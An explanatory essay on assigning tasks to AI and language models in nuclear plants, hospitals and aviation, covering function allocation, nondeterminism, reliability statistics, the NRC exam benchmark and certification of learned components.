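Function allocation comes before testing and approval, because the task determines how often a model may be wrong and who must notice its errors. Bye wants engineers to define a nuclear plant's operational boundaries first, work out from the risk what each one requires, and then ask whether a given technology meets the requirement, rather than start from what the technology can do. He threw away a draft of his paper that Copilot, an AI assistant, had written from the abstract, because he disagreed with it. The draft listed the capabilities of AI and concluded that AI redefines the plant's operational boundaries.

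### Lists of what people and machines do better

Engineers used to begin with a list of what people and machines each do better. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published the best-known one in 1951. It includes improvising and using judgement among people's strengths, and fast, repetitive work among machines'. A designer could compare each function with the list and assign it to a person or a machine.

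Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, looked for a better approach than these lists. They work at the NRC, whose guidance on function allocation still rests mainly on a 1983 study. They screened 8,729 publications from several industries, excluding driving, and analysed 123. They found several reasons why the lists are too crude. Machines now match or beat people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. The lists never explained how to divide the functions of a complex system. They also assign each function to either a person or a machine, although the two often share one, as when a computerised procedure gathers and evaluates plant data while an operator oversees it.

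One example is a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets reactor coolant leak into the steam system. The reactor should shut down automatically, and if it does not, the operator shuts it down, so the person is the back-up for the machine. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator by closing a series of valves. Automation could take over some of these actions while the operator concentrates on harder decisions. Meanwhile, water circulates naturally over the fuel and cools it. Fitts's list, which compares the abilities of people and machines, has no category for this cooling because neither has to control it, though one of them still has to monitor it.

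The lists still influence the research. Nearly all the papers that discuss keeping people involved say a human should make the decisions, especially where the risk is high. This rule does little to protect an operator who cannot tell that an LLM's summary is false.

The same papers favour dynamic allocation, in which tasks move between people and automation as the workload changes. They present evidence that it maintains operators' situation awareness and skills better than a fixed division. Their argument depends partly on automation behaving predictably in routine work. An LLM may not, and a system that gives it more tasks whenever the operator is overloaded does so when the operator has the least time to check its work.

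### Five questions about a proposed task

Bye does not offer a checklist, but his analysis contains the questions for one. He starts from the NRC's definition of risk, which asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. He also asks who will use the output and on which system the safety claim rests. An engineer could take the questions in this order:

1. What exactly is the task? "Help with alarms" is too vague to test. "Group the active alarms by the system they come from" is specific enough.
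2. Who will use the output, and for what? A maintenance planner and a control room operator may read the same sentence and do very different things with it.
3. How much time does the user have to check the output, and what can they check it against?
4. What is the worst that could happen if the output is wrong, or leaves something out, and nobody notices?
5. Would another system, independent of the model, prevent that result? If so, the safety claim can rest on that system. Otherwise it rests on the model and on the person checking it.

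The list leaves out the likelihood of an error because nobody can know that for an LLM until they have measured it on the chosen task. But some tasks can be ruled out without measurement. If an error could kill someone, the user has no time to find it, and nothing else would stop it, then the safety claim depends on the model alone. No LLM comes close to the reliability that nuclear process control requires.

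Other tasks become acceptable once engineers change them. Dickerson and colleagues describe an older framework that distinguishes three ways of using automation: handing over a whole task, splitting it between person and machine, and changing the task itself. In a split task, the machine might identify targets and a person might decide what to do about them.

### What Bye would allow in a nuclear plant

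Bye defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, and he includes the operators in it. He starts with the equipment and works outwards.

The innermost part is automatic control. Here Bye would consider a learned controller, such as one for the level in a tank, if engineers limit its inputs and outputs. It might read only the level and the inflow, and set only one valve. Engineers can then test what can go wrong and how often. They also know the worst it can do is leave the valve fully open or fully closed, so they can add independent protection, such as a separate switch that stops the pump when the tank is nearly full.

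Confinement needs this second layer because a controller that operates only one valve can still flood the tank. The protection must also be independent of the controller. If the switch and the controller shared a level sensor, one fault in it could defeat both. Bye admits that nobody has settled the criteria for calling a system confined, and he worries about common causes of failure that engineers have not thought of.

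An LLM that writes free text is much harder to confine. Engineers can restrict what it reads and cut every connection to the equipment, but its output goes to a person, who can operate anything in the control room.

Bye would not put AI in charge of the next layer, the safety system, where the nuclear industry has been wary even of ordinary digital equipment. He does mention a proposal by the safety researcher R. Winther for using AI safely even when the AI itself is not safe. For instance, a model might monitor for early signs of trouble alongside a conventional shutdown system. The plant's safety claim would rely only on the conventional system, which the model could not block or delay.

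Bye can imagine AI supporting control room operators at every stage, from detecting a problem to diagnosing it, planning a response and carrying it out. He would allow this only with human oversight and control, and after tests in simulated conditions. For diagnosis, he asks whether an LLM should suggest possible causes or present a final answer. Suggesting causes is safer, because operators who are given a wrong final answer may stop looking for the real fault, whereas a wrong suggestion wastes some of their time.

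Bye also considers a plant that AI runs without a control room. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how bad the worst accident could be, so he thinks it might be acceptable for a nuclear battery in a satellite, a plant deep underground in a remote place, or one on the moon. He expects normal industrial plants to still need some human oversight.

Bye is most permissive about off-line work. In the 1990s, researchers at Halden were already using an early form of machine learning to validate signals and calibrate instruments, and many plants now use machine learning to decide when equipment needs maintenance. The users are engineers who do not control the plant and have time to think through a recommendation. He would also accept LLMs for optimisation and new designs, provided that engineers verify and validate the results in a way that regulators approve.

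Having more time to check does not make the worst outcome less severe. A maintenance mistake can leave a hidden weakness that appears months later, when a pump has to start and cannot. Bye raises the same concern about design, where AI may introduce hidden faults if its models' assumptions do not hold, leaving operators to deal with them during operation.

### When an off-line tool enters the control loop

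Plants keep large collections of reports on past events, and LLMs have become popular for searching them and grouping the lessons. Bye recalls someone describing this use as "like search on steroids". He sees no regulatory concern as long as engineers use the results to look for improvements, because the tool only adds to what they can find. This view is slightly too generous, since an engineer may take an empty search result as proof that something has never happened.

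The assessment changes when an operator consults the same tool during a disturbance. Suppose a pump is vibrating and the operator asks what caused similar vibration before. The tool's answer is a worn bearing, and the operator stops the pump. The model and the reports are unchanged, but the user now has minutes instead of weeks, and the answer affects the plant at once. Bye would treat a tool used this way like any other advisory system in the control loop. He would do the same if a plant connected the tool to an online centre whose experts can change the process themselves.

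A tool can also enter the loop without a technical connection. An operator might phone an engineer who reads out the tool's answer, and an analyst who checked only technical connections would miss this. Bye thinks there is probably no fixed rule for deciding when a system is in the loop, and he tells engineers to look for hidden links. To find them, engineers would need to ask operators where they turn for help when something goes wrong. They could then assess the tool for live use, or block access to it and give the operators something better.

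### Why operators might want a model

Models might ease problems that their users already have. A single fault in a large plant can set off hundreds of alarms, and older control rooms have up to 2,500 installed, according to the NRC. Bye says that alarm floods have troubled the process industries for decades, and that operators often look for a pattern in the alarms to get an overview of the plant. A fair test of an AI filter would therefore compare the same operators with and without it during a flood, rather than compare the filter with a person who calmly reads every alarm.

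Staffing is another reason to give tasks to a model. Developers of small reactors want to run them at remote sites with fewer people, and many hospital wards cannot fill their shifts. A smaller crew has more use for a model's help but fewer people to check its work. Staff shortages are therefore a good argument for giving a model tasks that are much quicker to check than to do, such as finding the relevant page of a long manual, since the operator can read the page and see whether it applies.

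Some literature searches are too large for people to finish, as the review by Dickerson and colleagues shows. Two people independently read each of 2,088 abstracts, but the team still had to drop every keyword that returned more than 1,000 results, a limit it attributes to broad topics such as function allocation. The reviewers then found 44 more sources in the reference lists of the papers they had. An LLM could have read the discarded results and suggested candidates. A bad suggestion would have taken a reviewer a minute to reject, and any good one would have improved the review.

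### Filtering alarms

There is a strong case for using an alarm filter, but at worst it could hide the one alarm that identifies the fault, which would be serious. The operator would have seconds or minutes to notice. The automatic shutdown system would still act because it does not depend on the filter, but misled operators can override other automatic protection, as they did at Three Mile Island.

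The risk depends largely on whether the model removes alarms or only arranges them. If it groups and ranks them while the complete list stays on another screen, a mistake delays the operator but doesn't remove any information. Engineers could also write a fixed rule that keeps certain alarms at the top regardless of the model's ranking. Bye describes an LLM in this role as an addition to the operators' own analysis, which fits a model that only arranges alarms. Engineers would still need to run a trial to find out whether operators keep looking at the complete list.

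Engineers should first determine how much of the task conventional software can do. A fixed rule can suppress the low-flow alarm for a pump that an operator has deliberately switched off, and a tester can confirm that it always does. An LLM is worth considering only for the patterns that such rules cannot capture.

### Asking whether it is safe to raise power

The test rig in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, at Texas A&M University, heats its fluid with four electric heaters (15.7 kW combined) instead of nuclear fuel, and a motorised rod stands in for a control rod. An operator can type a request such as "advise if it is safe to increase reactor power". Software sends the request to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with the current sensor readings and a forecast from a digital twin, which is a simulation of the rig. A conventional controller keeps the safety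 interlocks. This allocation is reasonable for a research rig because an error could do little harm and the interlocks do not depend on the LLM.

In a real reactor, this request would delegate too much to the LLM. A few lines of conventional code could compare the forecast with the limits the developers gave the LLM, 80°C for the fluid and 200°C for the heaters, and would give the same answer every time. The rest of the task depends on whether the forecast is right, which the LLM had no tools to check. In the published example, the digital twin predicted a heating power of 5.33 kW when the true figure was 5.00 kW, and the LLM repeated 5.33 kW as the expected value. The twin also underestimated the electrical output by 42%.

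The forecast temperatures were mostly 2 to 4 degrees too low, which made the rig seem further from its limit than it was. The developers call this a conservative bias that adds to the safety margin, but it reduces the margin. The error was harmless here, with the heaters at about 90°C, but it would matter close to a limit. The developers suggest that operators can learn to compensate for the known errors, but this gives operators another task, and the LLM's fluent answer includes no reminder to do it.

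The evidence for the assistant is also thin. The developers present one full scenario, in which the rig goes from idle to producing power. They credit the LLM with the 5% steps and 30-second holds, but the answer they print contains only advice to move the rod gradually. They report no trial with operators, so their claim that the assistant reduces operators' mental workload is untested.

A safer task for the LLM would be to list the measurements that will come closest to their limits, with the forecast, the limit and the source of each number. The operators would then decide from their procedures whether to raise power. The developers' diagram also shows a path for sending the LLM's commands back to the rig. Using that path would let the LLM control the rig instead of only advising the operators, and engineers would have to allocate the tasks again from the start.

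### Moving the control rods

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, gave a language model the control task itself, though only in simulation. Their small model, with 360 million parameters, outputs six numbers that set a position, a time and a speed for each of two groups of control rods, known as banks. It gives one command per manoeuvre and gets no feedback while the power changes. They trained it on 100,000 simulated manoeuvres, then ran its commands for 2,000 new ones in a reactor simulator and compared the final power with the target.

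Every manoeuvre in the main test began with the rods in the same positions. Lee and colleagues also trained a variant on both those starting positions and their mirror image.

| Test | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, usual start | 92.0% | 97.4% | No more than 10% |
| Variant, usual start | 67.3% | 99.6% | 10.5% |
| Variant, mirrored start | 58.4% | 90.3% | 21.2% |

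The main model reached the 5% band in every medium and large power change but in only 86% of the small ones. Most of its misses came when it moved both banks at once, which it did 75 times and got right only 23 times.

Because this model's output is six numbers, engineers could restrict it far more tightly than the assistant on the test rig. A fixed rule could reject any command that moves both banks together, and a simulator could test each command before a rod moves. That simulator would have to be different from the one Lee and colleagues used. They trained and judged the main model on the same simulator, so a mistake in its physics would have gone unnoticed.

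Even with those limits, the model is not ready to control a reactor. Lee and colleagues say their results do not show that it is safe to deploy, because they did not test sensor faults, damaged equipment or abnormal conditions. They attribute the weaker results from the mirrored start to the geometry of the simulated reactor "rather than a model failure", but a power error of 21% would be equally serious for the plant whatever its cause.

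The task also may not need a language model. A simple conventional controller with six settings came within 5% of the target in 75.8% of the runs. It always succeeded in four of the six types of manoeuvre and struggled mainly with large reductions in power. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that better conventional controllers exist and plan to compare them later. If one of those performs as well as the language model, engineers should choose it, because they already know how to assure it.

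Lee and colleagues also suggest a more modest use, in which the model proposes dozens of manoeuvres, a simulation tests them, and the operators choose one. Because this happens during planning, the operators would have time to check the proposals, and they could reject them all and use their existing methods.

### Summarising a patient's record

Suppose a hospital uses an LLM to summarize patients' records for the doctor on the night shift, and one summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. The doctor has a few minutes for each patient, and the worst result is a fatal reaction. Prescribing software may provide independent protection by checking each order against a coded list of allergies. But if the allergy appears only in a scanned letter from another hospital, the software can't detect it, and the doctor may never open the letter.

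An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because the summary contains no sentence to doubt. The doctor would have to read the whole record to find it, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Telling the doctor to check the summary carefully would therefore achieve little.

The hospital can instead split the task between conventional software and the LLM. The software can copy the coded allergies and current medicines, unchanged, into a fixed place at the top of the page, and the LLM can summarise the medical history underneath. The software should show "no allergies recorded" differently from "patient has no known allergies", since the first may only mean that nobody asked.

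The LLM can also search every old letter and note for allergies missing from the coded list, which nobody on the ward has time to do. It would quote each passage it finds, and a pharmacist could read it in the original and correct the list. A false alarm would take the pharmacist a minute to dismiss. The search could still miss an allergy, so staff would have to keep asking patients about allergies even when it finds nothing.

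## Measuring how unpredictable a model is

Before engineers can measure how often a model gets its assigned task wrong, they have to decide what to count, because practitioners use the word "unpredictable" for at least five different problems.

| Problem | Usual cause | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the same input | Random choice of words; rounding that varies with hardware and server load | Repeat identical requests and compare the answers |
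| Large changes after a small rewording | The network responds to details that people ignore | Reword each test input without changing its meaning, and count the answers that change |
| Invented facts | The model produces likely text and does not check it | Compare every statement in a sample of outputs with the source |
| Failure outside the operational domain | The training data had few similar cases | Test at and beyond the stated limits, and count how often the system warns the user |
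| Changed behaviour after an update | New parameters, instructions, software or hardware | Rerun a fixed set of tests after every change |

All five affect LLMs. A frozen classifier cannot fabricate text, and it usually gives the same output for the same input, but small changes to the input, unfamiliar cases and updates can still make it unpredictable.

### Why the same question gets different answers

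A setting called temperature controls how randomly LLM software picks each token, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. Even at zero, the text generated from the same input often varies between runs, although it should be identical.

The cause is rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

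An LLM performs billions of such sums for each token. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Everything the model writes after that point can differ.

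Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from an AI company, traces most of the variation to changes in the load on the server from other users. The server handles several requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The article rejects, for the normal running of an LLM, the common explanation that the order changes because a graphics processor (GPU) does many sums at once and they finish in a random sequence. Because a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is, a hospital that tests an assistant on a quiet server may not see every answer its staff will get on a busy one.

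Thinking Machines asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so counting different texts overstates how unpredictable the model is. For a control room assistant, engineers should count how often the diagnosis or the recommended action changes.

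When the company made the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

A model's output can also vary with the hardware it runs on. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU number and batch size. For one model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics test was about 9 percentage points, or about three of the test's 30 questions. Someone comparing two models could easily mistake that for a real difference. Calculating with more digits almost removed the variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, point out that extra digits make differences in output rare but don't rule them out, because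 different GPUs still add numbers in different orders. They fixed the order and got identical results for the model's main calculations on three generations of GPU. A plant that runs a model on its own computers can therefore ask for exact repetition, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on what the vendor offers.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a simple consistency score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which draws partly on aviation and nuclear practice. They tested agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks with software tools. A tester runs each task several times, finds the share of successes *p*, calculates (2*p* − 1)², and averages the result over all tasks. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds scores 1. A task that always fails also scores 1, so the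 score means little without the accuracy.

### Repeatable and still unpredictable

A deterministic system always gives the same output for identical input. A predictable system behaves as an informed user would expect, even on inputs nobody has tried. A system can have either property without the other, though people often treat them as one. For example, an LLM that varies its wording but always identifies the right fault is not deterministic, but it is predictable in the way that matters to an operator.

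A model that repeats the same wrong answer is more dangerous than one whose answers vary. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) set an LLM's temperature to zero and report that its scores are exactly reproducible. Even their best version got about one question in five wrong. An operator who repeated a question to check a wrong answer would get the same answer again, and might take it as confirmation.

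Classifiers show the same gap. The National Academies describe a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled correctly. After researchers made a change too small for a person to see, AlexNet labelled the bus an ostrich. They designed the change to cause an error, and ordinary camera noise would rarely do so, but the example shows that a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on an almost identical one.

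This limits Bye's view that engineers can treat much of machine learning as deterministic software. Repeatable outputs are enough for his confined tank controller because it has few inputs, and engineers can test closely spaced values across their whole range. They cannot do this for models that take photographs or sentences, because there are far too many possible inputs.

Exact repetition can also hide useful information. Suppose that an LLM with some randomness gives a worn bearing as the cause of a fault in six runs out of ten and a loose mounting in four. An engineer can tell from the split that the model has no firm basis for either answer, whereas a single run at temperature zero would show only the bearing. For testing, Yuan and colleagues recommend many random runs, reporting the average with error bars, when there is enough computing power. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against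 deterministic operation altogether, but this goes too far for a cockpit or a control room, where investigators need to reproduce what the crew saw. Engineers could use random runs in testing and exact repetition in service. With either method, they can find a mistake that the model makes every time only by comparing its answers with the correct ones.

### Rewording, false statements and unfamiliar cases

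A small change in the input usually affects an LLM's output more than repeating the same input does. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini, an older small model, produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero, and in 57% of runs with slightly altered inputs. For Llama 3.1 8B, an even smaller model, the figures were 9% and 27%. The comparison was of wording, so many of the distinct outputs may have meant the same thing. Neither model is close to today's best.

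Rabanser and colleagues measure sensitivity to wording by dividing the accuracy on reworded tasks by the accuracy on the originals. If rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, this ratio stays at 1 even though twenty answers have changed. Engineers should therefore compare the answers task by task. In a control room, they would also need to vary inputs other than the operator's question, for instance by listing the same alarms in a different order or giving a pressure in different units.

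Testers measure invented facts by splitting each output into separate statements and checking each one against the plant log or the patient's record. They also need a list of what the output should have contained, or they will miss omissions such as the penicillin allergy in the hospital example. Scoring whole summaries is much less informative, because a wrong time and a wrong drug then count as the same failure.

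Some errors would matter less if the system could warn the user about them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore test a model's stated confidence for calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help a busy pilot decide which answers to check. The pilots' federations asked for a display of confidence, and a test of that display would have to cover discrimination as well as calibration.

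Failures outside the operational domain are difficult to measure because someone must first define where the domain ends. According to the National Academies, engineers cannot trust a learned model on inputs that its training data did not cover, and existing methods have difficulty recognising such inputs. The boundary is especially vague for general-purpose models, since only their enormous training sets define it. The buyer therefore has to define a domain for the chosen task. For an alarm assistant, this definition might list the permitted plant states, alarm systems and number of failed sensors. Testers can then try cases inside, near and beyond those limits.

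### When an update changes the answers

A vendor can change a model's behaviour by retraining it or by changing the software around it. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one Llama model puts the current date into its hidden instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the date changed, so the model received a different input for the same question. Outputs that would otherwise have matched diverged by up to 37.6%. This could easily have been mistaken for a hardware fault.

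According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and it supplies a "fingerprint", a code that helps them notice when the system has changed. The code does not show whether the answers have become worse. To check that, a hospital would rerun a fixed set of cases with known answers after each change. It should count answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that improved, because a better average can hide new mistakes in the cases that matter most.

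Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy rose but reliability improved only slightly. The models are older than today's and the tasks came from general benchmarks, so the result may not hold for a current model that filters alarms. But it is a good reason to measure reliability again after an upgrade rather than assume it has improved.

### Testing by averages and testing by hazards

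According to a National Academies report, machine learning and safety engineering, the two professions that would have to do this measuring, have little contact with each other. The report's main finding is that the two fields have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them. It covers machine learning in general, and most of its examples come from self-driving cars and image recognition.

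Safety engineers start by listing the ways a system could hurt someone and estimating the risk of each. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle how much risk is tolerable. The engineers then divide this risk among the parts of the system, write requirements for each part and check the finished design against them. They often collect the evidence in a document called a safety case, which is valid only for the conditions it describes.

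Machine learning developers adjust a model's parameters to reduce its average error on a set of examples, then usually report its score on examples it has not seen. A harmless mistake and a fatal one can lower this score by the same amount. According to the National Academies, established methods for validating software are generally incompatible with components developed this way.

An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, while safety standards make it possible for critical subsystems to reach failure rates below one in a billion. The National Academies call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone" and conclude that designers must build systems that tolerate frequent perception errors.

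Machine learning developers can reasonably object to a method that starts with a complete list of conditions. Companies want learned components largely because they can handle conditions that nobody could list in advance, such as an unfamiliar object on a road, so the method would rule out their most valuable uses. But developers can't show that a test sample represents conditions nobody can describe, so their own score is meaningless too.

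### From 94% correct to one failure in a million

The gap is just as wide between the two figures Bye compares for nuclear power, 94% correct and one failure in a million. He writes the second as "10E-6", which in standard computer notation means one in 100,000. With that value, the multiples below would be a tenth as large, but the conclusion would be the same.

A system that is right 94% of the time has an error rate of 0.06. Dividing by the target gives

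0.06 ÷ 0.000001 = 60,000,

so the system fails 60,000 times too often. Now suppose that a person checks every answer and catches 95% of the errors, which is an assumption chosen for the sum and not a finding. The remaining 5% get through:

0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003.

This is still 3,000 times the target. If operators used the system ten times an hour, the checker would miss an error about every 33 hours.

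A better model might really fail only once in a million uses, but someone would have to show it. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials that a system with a rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

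For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The tester therefore needs about 3 ÷ *p* trials, or 3 million when *p* is one in a million. A single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. If an expert spent one minute judging each answer, 3 million trials would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 working years. A simulator that records the true fault could score many answers automatically, but the result would be no more reliable than the simulator.

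These calculations assume that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. For example, a model could be right in 99% of routine cases but only 49% of disturbances, and still score 94% on a test in which nine tenths of the cases were routine. The checker's mistakes may cluster too, because the most plausible false statements are the hardest to catch. Repeating one question 3 million times on a deterministic model amounts to a single trial, and testing small variations on a hundred scenarios provides little more evidence than a hundred trials. The trials must also resemble the conditions in service, and the count must restart after any update that changes the model's behaviour.

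These calculations also treat every error as harmful, which is too pessimistic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. If only one in a thousand of the errors that escape the checker were dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors would be 0.003 × 0.001, or three in a million. That is close to the target, so engineers relying on this argument need good evidence for the one-in-a-thousand figure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

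Finally, 94% correct is a rate per use, or per demand, while engineers often state failure rates per hour. Bye does not say which he means. The same rate per use can produce very different rates per hour, depending on how often the system is used. At one error per million uses, a system that operators consult ten times an hour, day and night, would make an error about every 11 years, while one they consult once a month would make one about every 83,000 years.

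### An LLM takes the reactor operator examination

Hwang and colleagues chose a standard that the nuclear industry already applied to people, the NRC's Generic Fundamentals Examination. This multiple-choice test for prospective reactor operators covered reactor physics, plant components and thermodynamics. Each exam had 50 questions with four options, and the pass mark was 80% with no rounding up. The researchers used all 14 exams from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two main American reactor types, which gave 697 usable questions.

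The study tested one model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, which can read diagrams and runs on a single workstation. It excluded the large commercial models because nuclear companies are often not allowed to send plant information to an outside server. Those models might well score higher.

The researchers compared eight versions. Some used the original model, and others used a copy they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question bank, with worked explanations by another LLM. They first removed every bank question whose text matched one in the test papers. In most versions, software also split government handbooks, either into pieces of equal length or at section headings, then searched them and added relevant passages to the prompt. In two versions, the training examples also contained such passages.

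| Model | No handbook passages | Pieces of equal length | Pieces cut at headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.94%, 0 passes | 62.27%, 0 passes | 64.56%, 0 passes |
| Fine-tuned | 75.61%, 4 passes | 79.77%, 8 passes | 77.62%, 5 passes |
| Fine-tuned with passages | Not tested | 77.47%, 5 passes | 75.47%, 4 passes |

The percentages cover all questions, and the passes are out of 14 exam papers. Guessing would give 25%. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the best version's true accuracy could be above or below the pass mark, since the 95% interval runs from 76.6% to 82.6%. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the model passes the examination, and remark that nobody would call a human who passed 8 of 14 sittings reliably qualified. Some test questions still resembled training questions after the clean-up, but removing 93 of them left the best accuracy almost unchanged, at 79.80%.

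Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of reliability. By the calculation above, 697 correct answers out of 697 would show only that the error rate on such questions is probably below 0.43%, which is 4,300 times one in a million. The questions are also quite unlike an operator's work. They leave out emergency procedures and plant-specific details, nothing changes while the candidate thinks, and one of the four options is always right. The researchers did not check the model's reasoning, so a correct letter earned full credit even with a false explanation, which an operator in a control room might act on.

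The examination is more informative about people because it is only one stage of their assessment, which also includes a written test about their own plant and an operating test. An examiner can also reasonably assume that someone who understands pumps well enough to answer forty questions could answer a slightly different one. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for an LLM, and the school bus example is a reason to doubt it.

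The study also contains examples of two problems from the start of this section. When the researchers added handbook passages of equal length to the original model's prompts, without retraining it, its overall accuracy rose by ten points, but its correct answers on the 136 questions with a figure fell from 97 to 85. A company that looked only at the average would have approved the change. In the second example, the original model scored 3.7 points below its average for that reactor type on a 2015 exam paper, and the best fine-tuned version scored 11.3 points below. The researchers infer that the training questions covered some of the paper's content thinly. They add that an assistant with such a gap would not signal it through lower confidence, which is plausible, but they did not measure confidence.

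### Human operators also make mistakes

Supporters of these models can reply that people fail too. A candidate could get one question in five wrong and still pass the examination. Every operator makes more than one mistake in a million decisions, and a plant's other layers of protection allow for that, so it would be unfair to demand one in a million from the model alone.

The reply is a good argument against an impossible standard, but it doesn't show that any particular model is good enough. As with the alarm filter, a fair test would compare crews who use the model with crews who don't. Both groups would need the same information, time and scenarios, including faults the developers had not seen when they built the system. The researchers would grade errors by their consequences and count only those that nobody corrected in time. Hwang and colleagues made no such comparison, because they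 measured the model against a pass mark rather than human candidates' scores on the same exam papers.

For the human half of this comparison, analysts already use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely a crew is to fail at a particular action. Bye thinks most modern methods will still work when the crew uses AI, because they start from the person's role rather than the technology. He also suggests that AI may not introduce ways of failing beyond those of other automation.

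That last suggestion is doubtful for LLMs. Unlike a human crew, a model does not get tired. But if forty plants use the same frozen model, a flaw in it can mislead all forty crews in the same situation, whereas forty operators working without it would probably not all make the same mistake. An average error rate would not show this, so the comparison would also have to record how often separate crews made the same mistake.

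## Getting a learned component approved in aviation

Even if a component does well in trials, the aviation authority must accept its assurance before a company can install it in an airliner or a control tower. Assurance is the organised evidence that the component is safe enough for its stated use. The rules for this evidence are designed for software that people write line by line. Regulators in Europe and the United States are adapting them, mainly to frozen models with narrow tasks, and have made less progress on generative models.

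### The usual route for software

Engineers start from the harm a failure could do. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, uses five design assurance levels (DALs), from level A for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident to level E for software with no effect on safety. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D, where a failure would have minor effects.

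The developer then writes requirements, such as "warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up", and programmers write code for each one. Reviewers check that every requirement has code and that all the code traces back to a requirement, because code that doesn't may do something nobody asked for.

The tests also come from the requirements. Engineers measure how much of the code these tests run, which they call structural coverage. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every decision both ways. At level A they must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough for the landing gear warning. An aircraft at 400 feet should set off the warning with its gear up but not with its gear down, which shows that the gear position matters. An aircraft at 600 feet with its gear up should not set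 it off, which shows that the height matters too.

This process assumes that careful development, with more checks at the higher levels, leaves few enough errors in the software. It therefore doesn't require the millions of trials that a statistical proof would need, but it also doesn't produce a failure rate.

### Where the chain breaks

Now suppose the developer trains a neural network to recognise a runway in camera images. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describes the problems this causes. Nobody can break "recognise a runway" down into rules for a programmer, so the training images define the behaviour instead. Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, and a reviewer cannot link any single weight to a requirement. Structural coverage also stops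 being useful, because every input exercises the whole network to some degree. The network may still miss the runway in other images after a single photograph has given 100% coverage.

Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, because the model responds consistently to similar inputs. That is not always true, since the altered photograph of a school bus showed that similar inputs can produce different outputs. EUROCAE, a European standards group, overstates the problem on its web page *Artificial Intelligence* when it attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. A small frozen network on fixed hardware need not have these qualities.

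Regulators accept that their existing rules are inadequate for machine learning. For example, the UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* calls the current certification specifications inadequate for such systems, citing those for small aeroplanes.

### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which was new when Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) described it. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform well enough on new data. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with the design steps down one side and the matching tests up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, making a W.

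A tool could predict how fast a departing aircraft will climb, so that a controller can see whether it will pass safely above another. Climb-rate prediction is one of the worked cases in a 2024 EASA concept paper, but the details of this example are invented.

The developer first defines the operational domain. It might cover forty types of airliner between 5,000 and 40,000 feet in one country's airspace, with wind data less than an hour old. The requirements state how accurate the prediction must be within that domain and what the display should show outside it.

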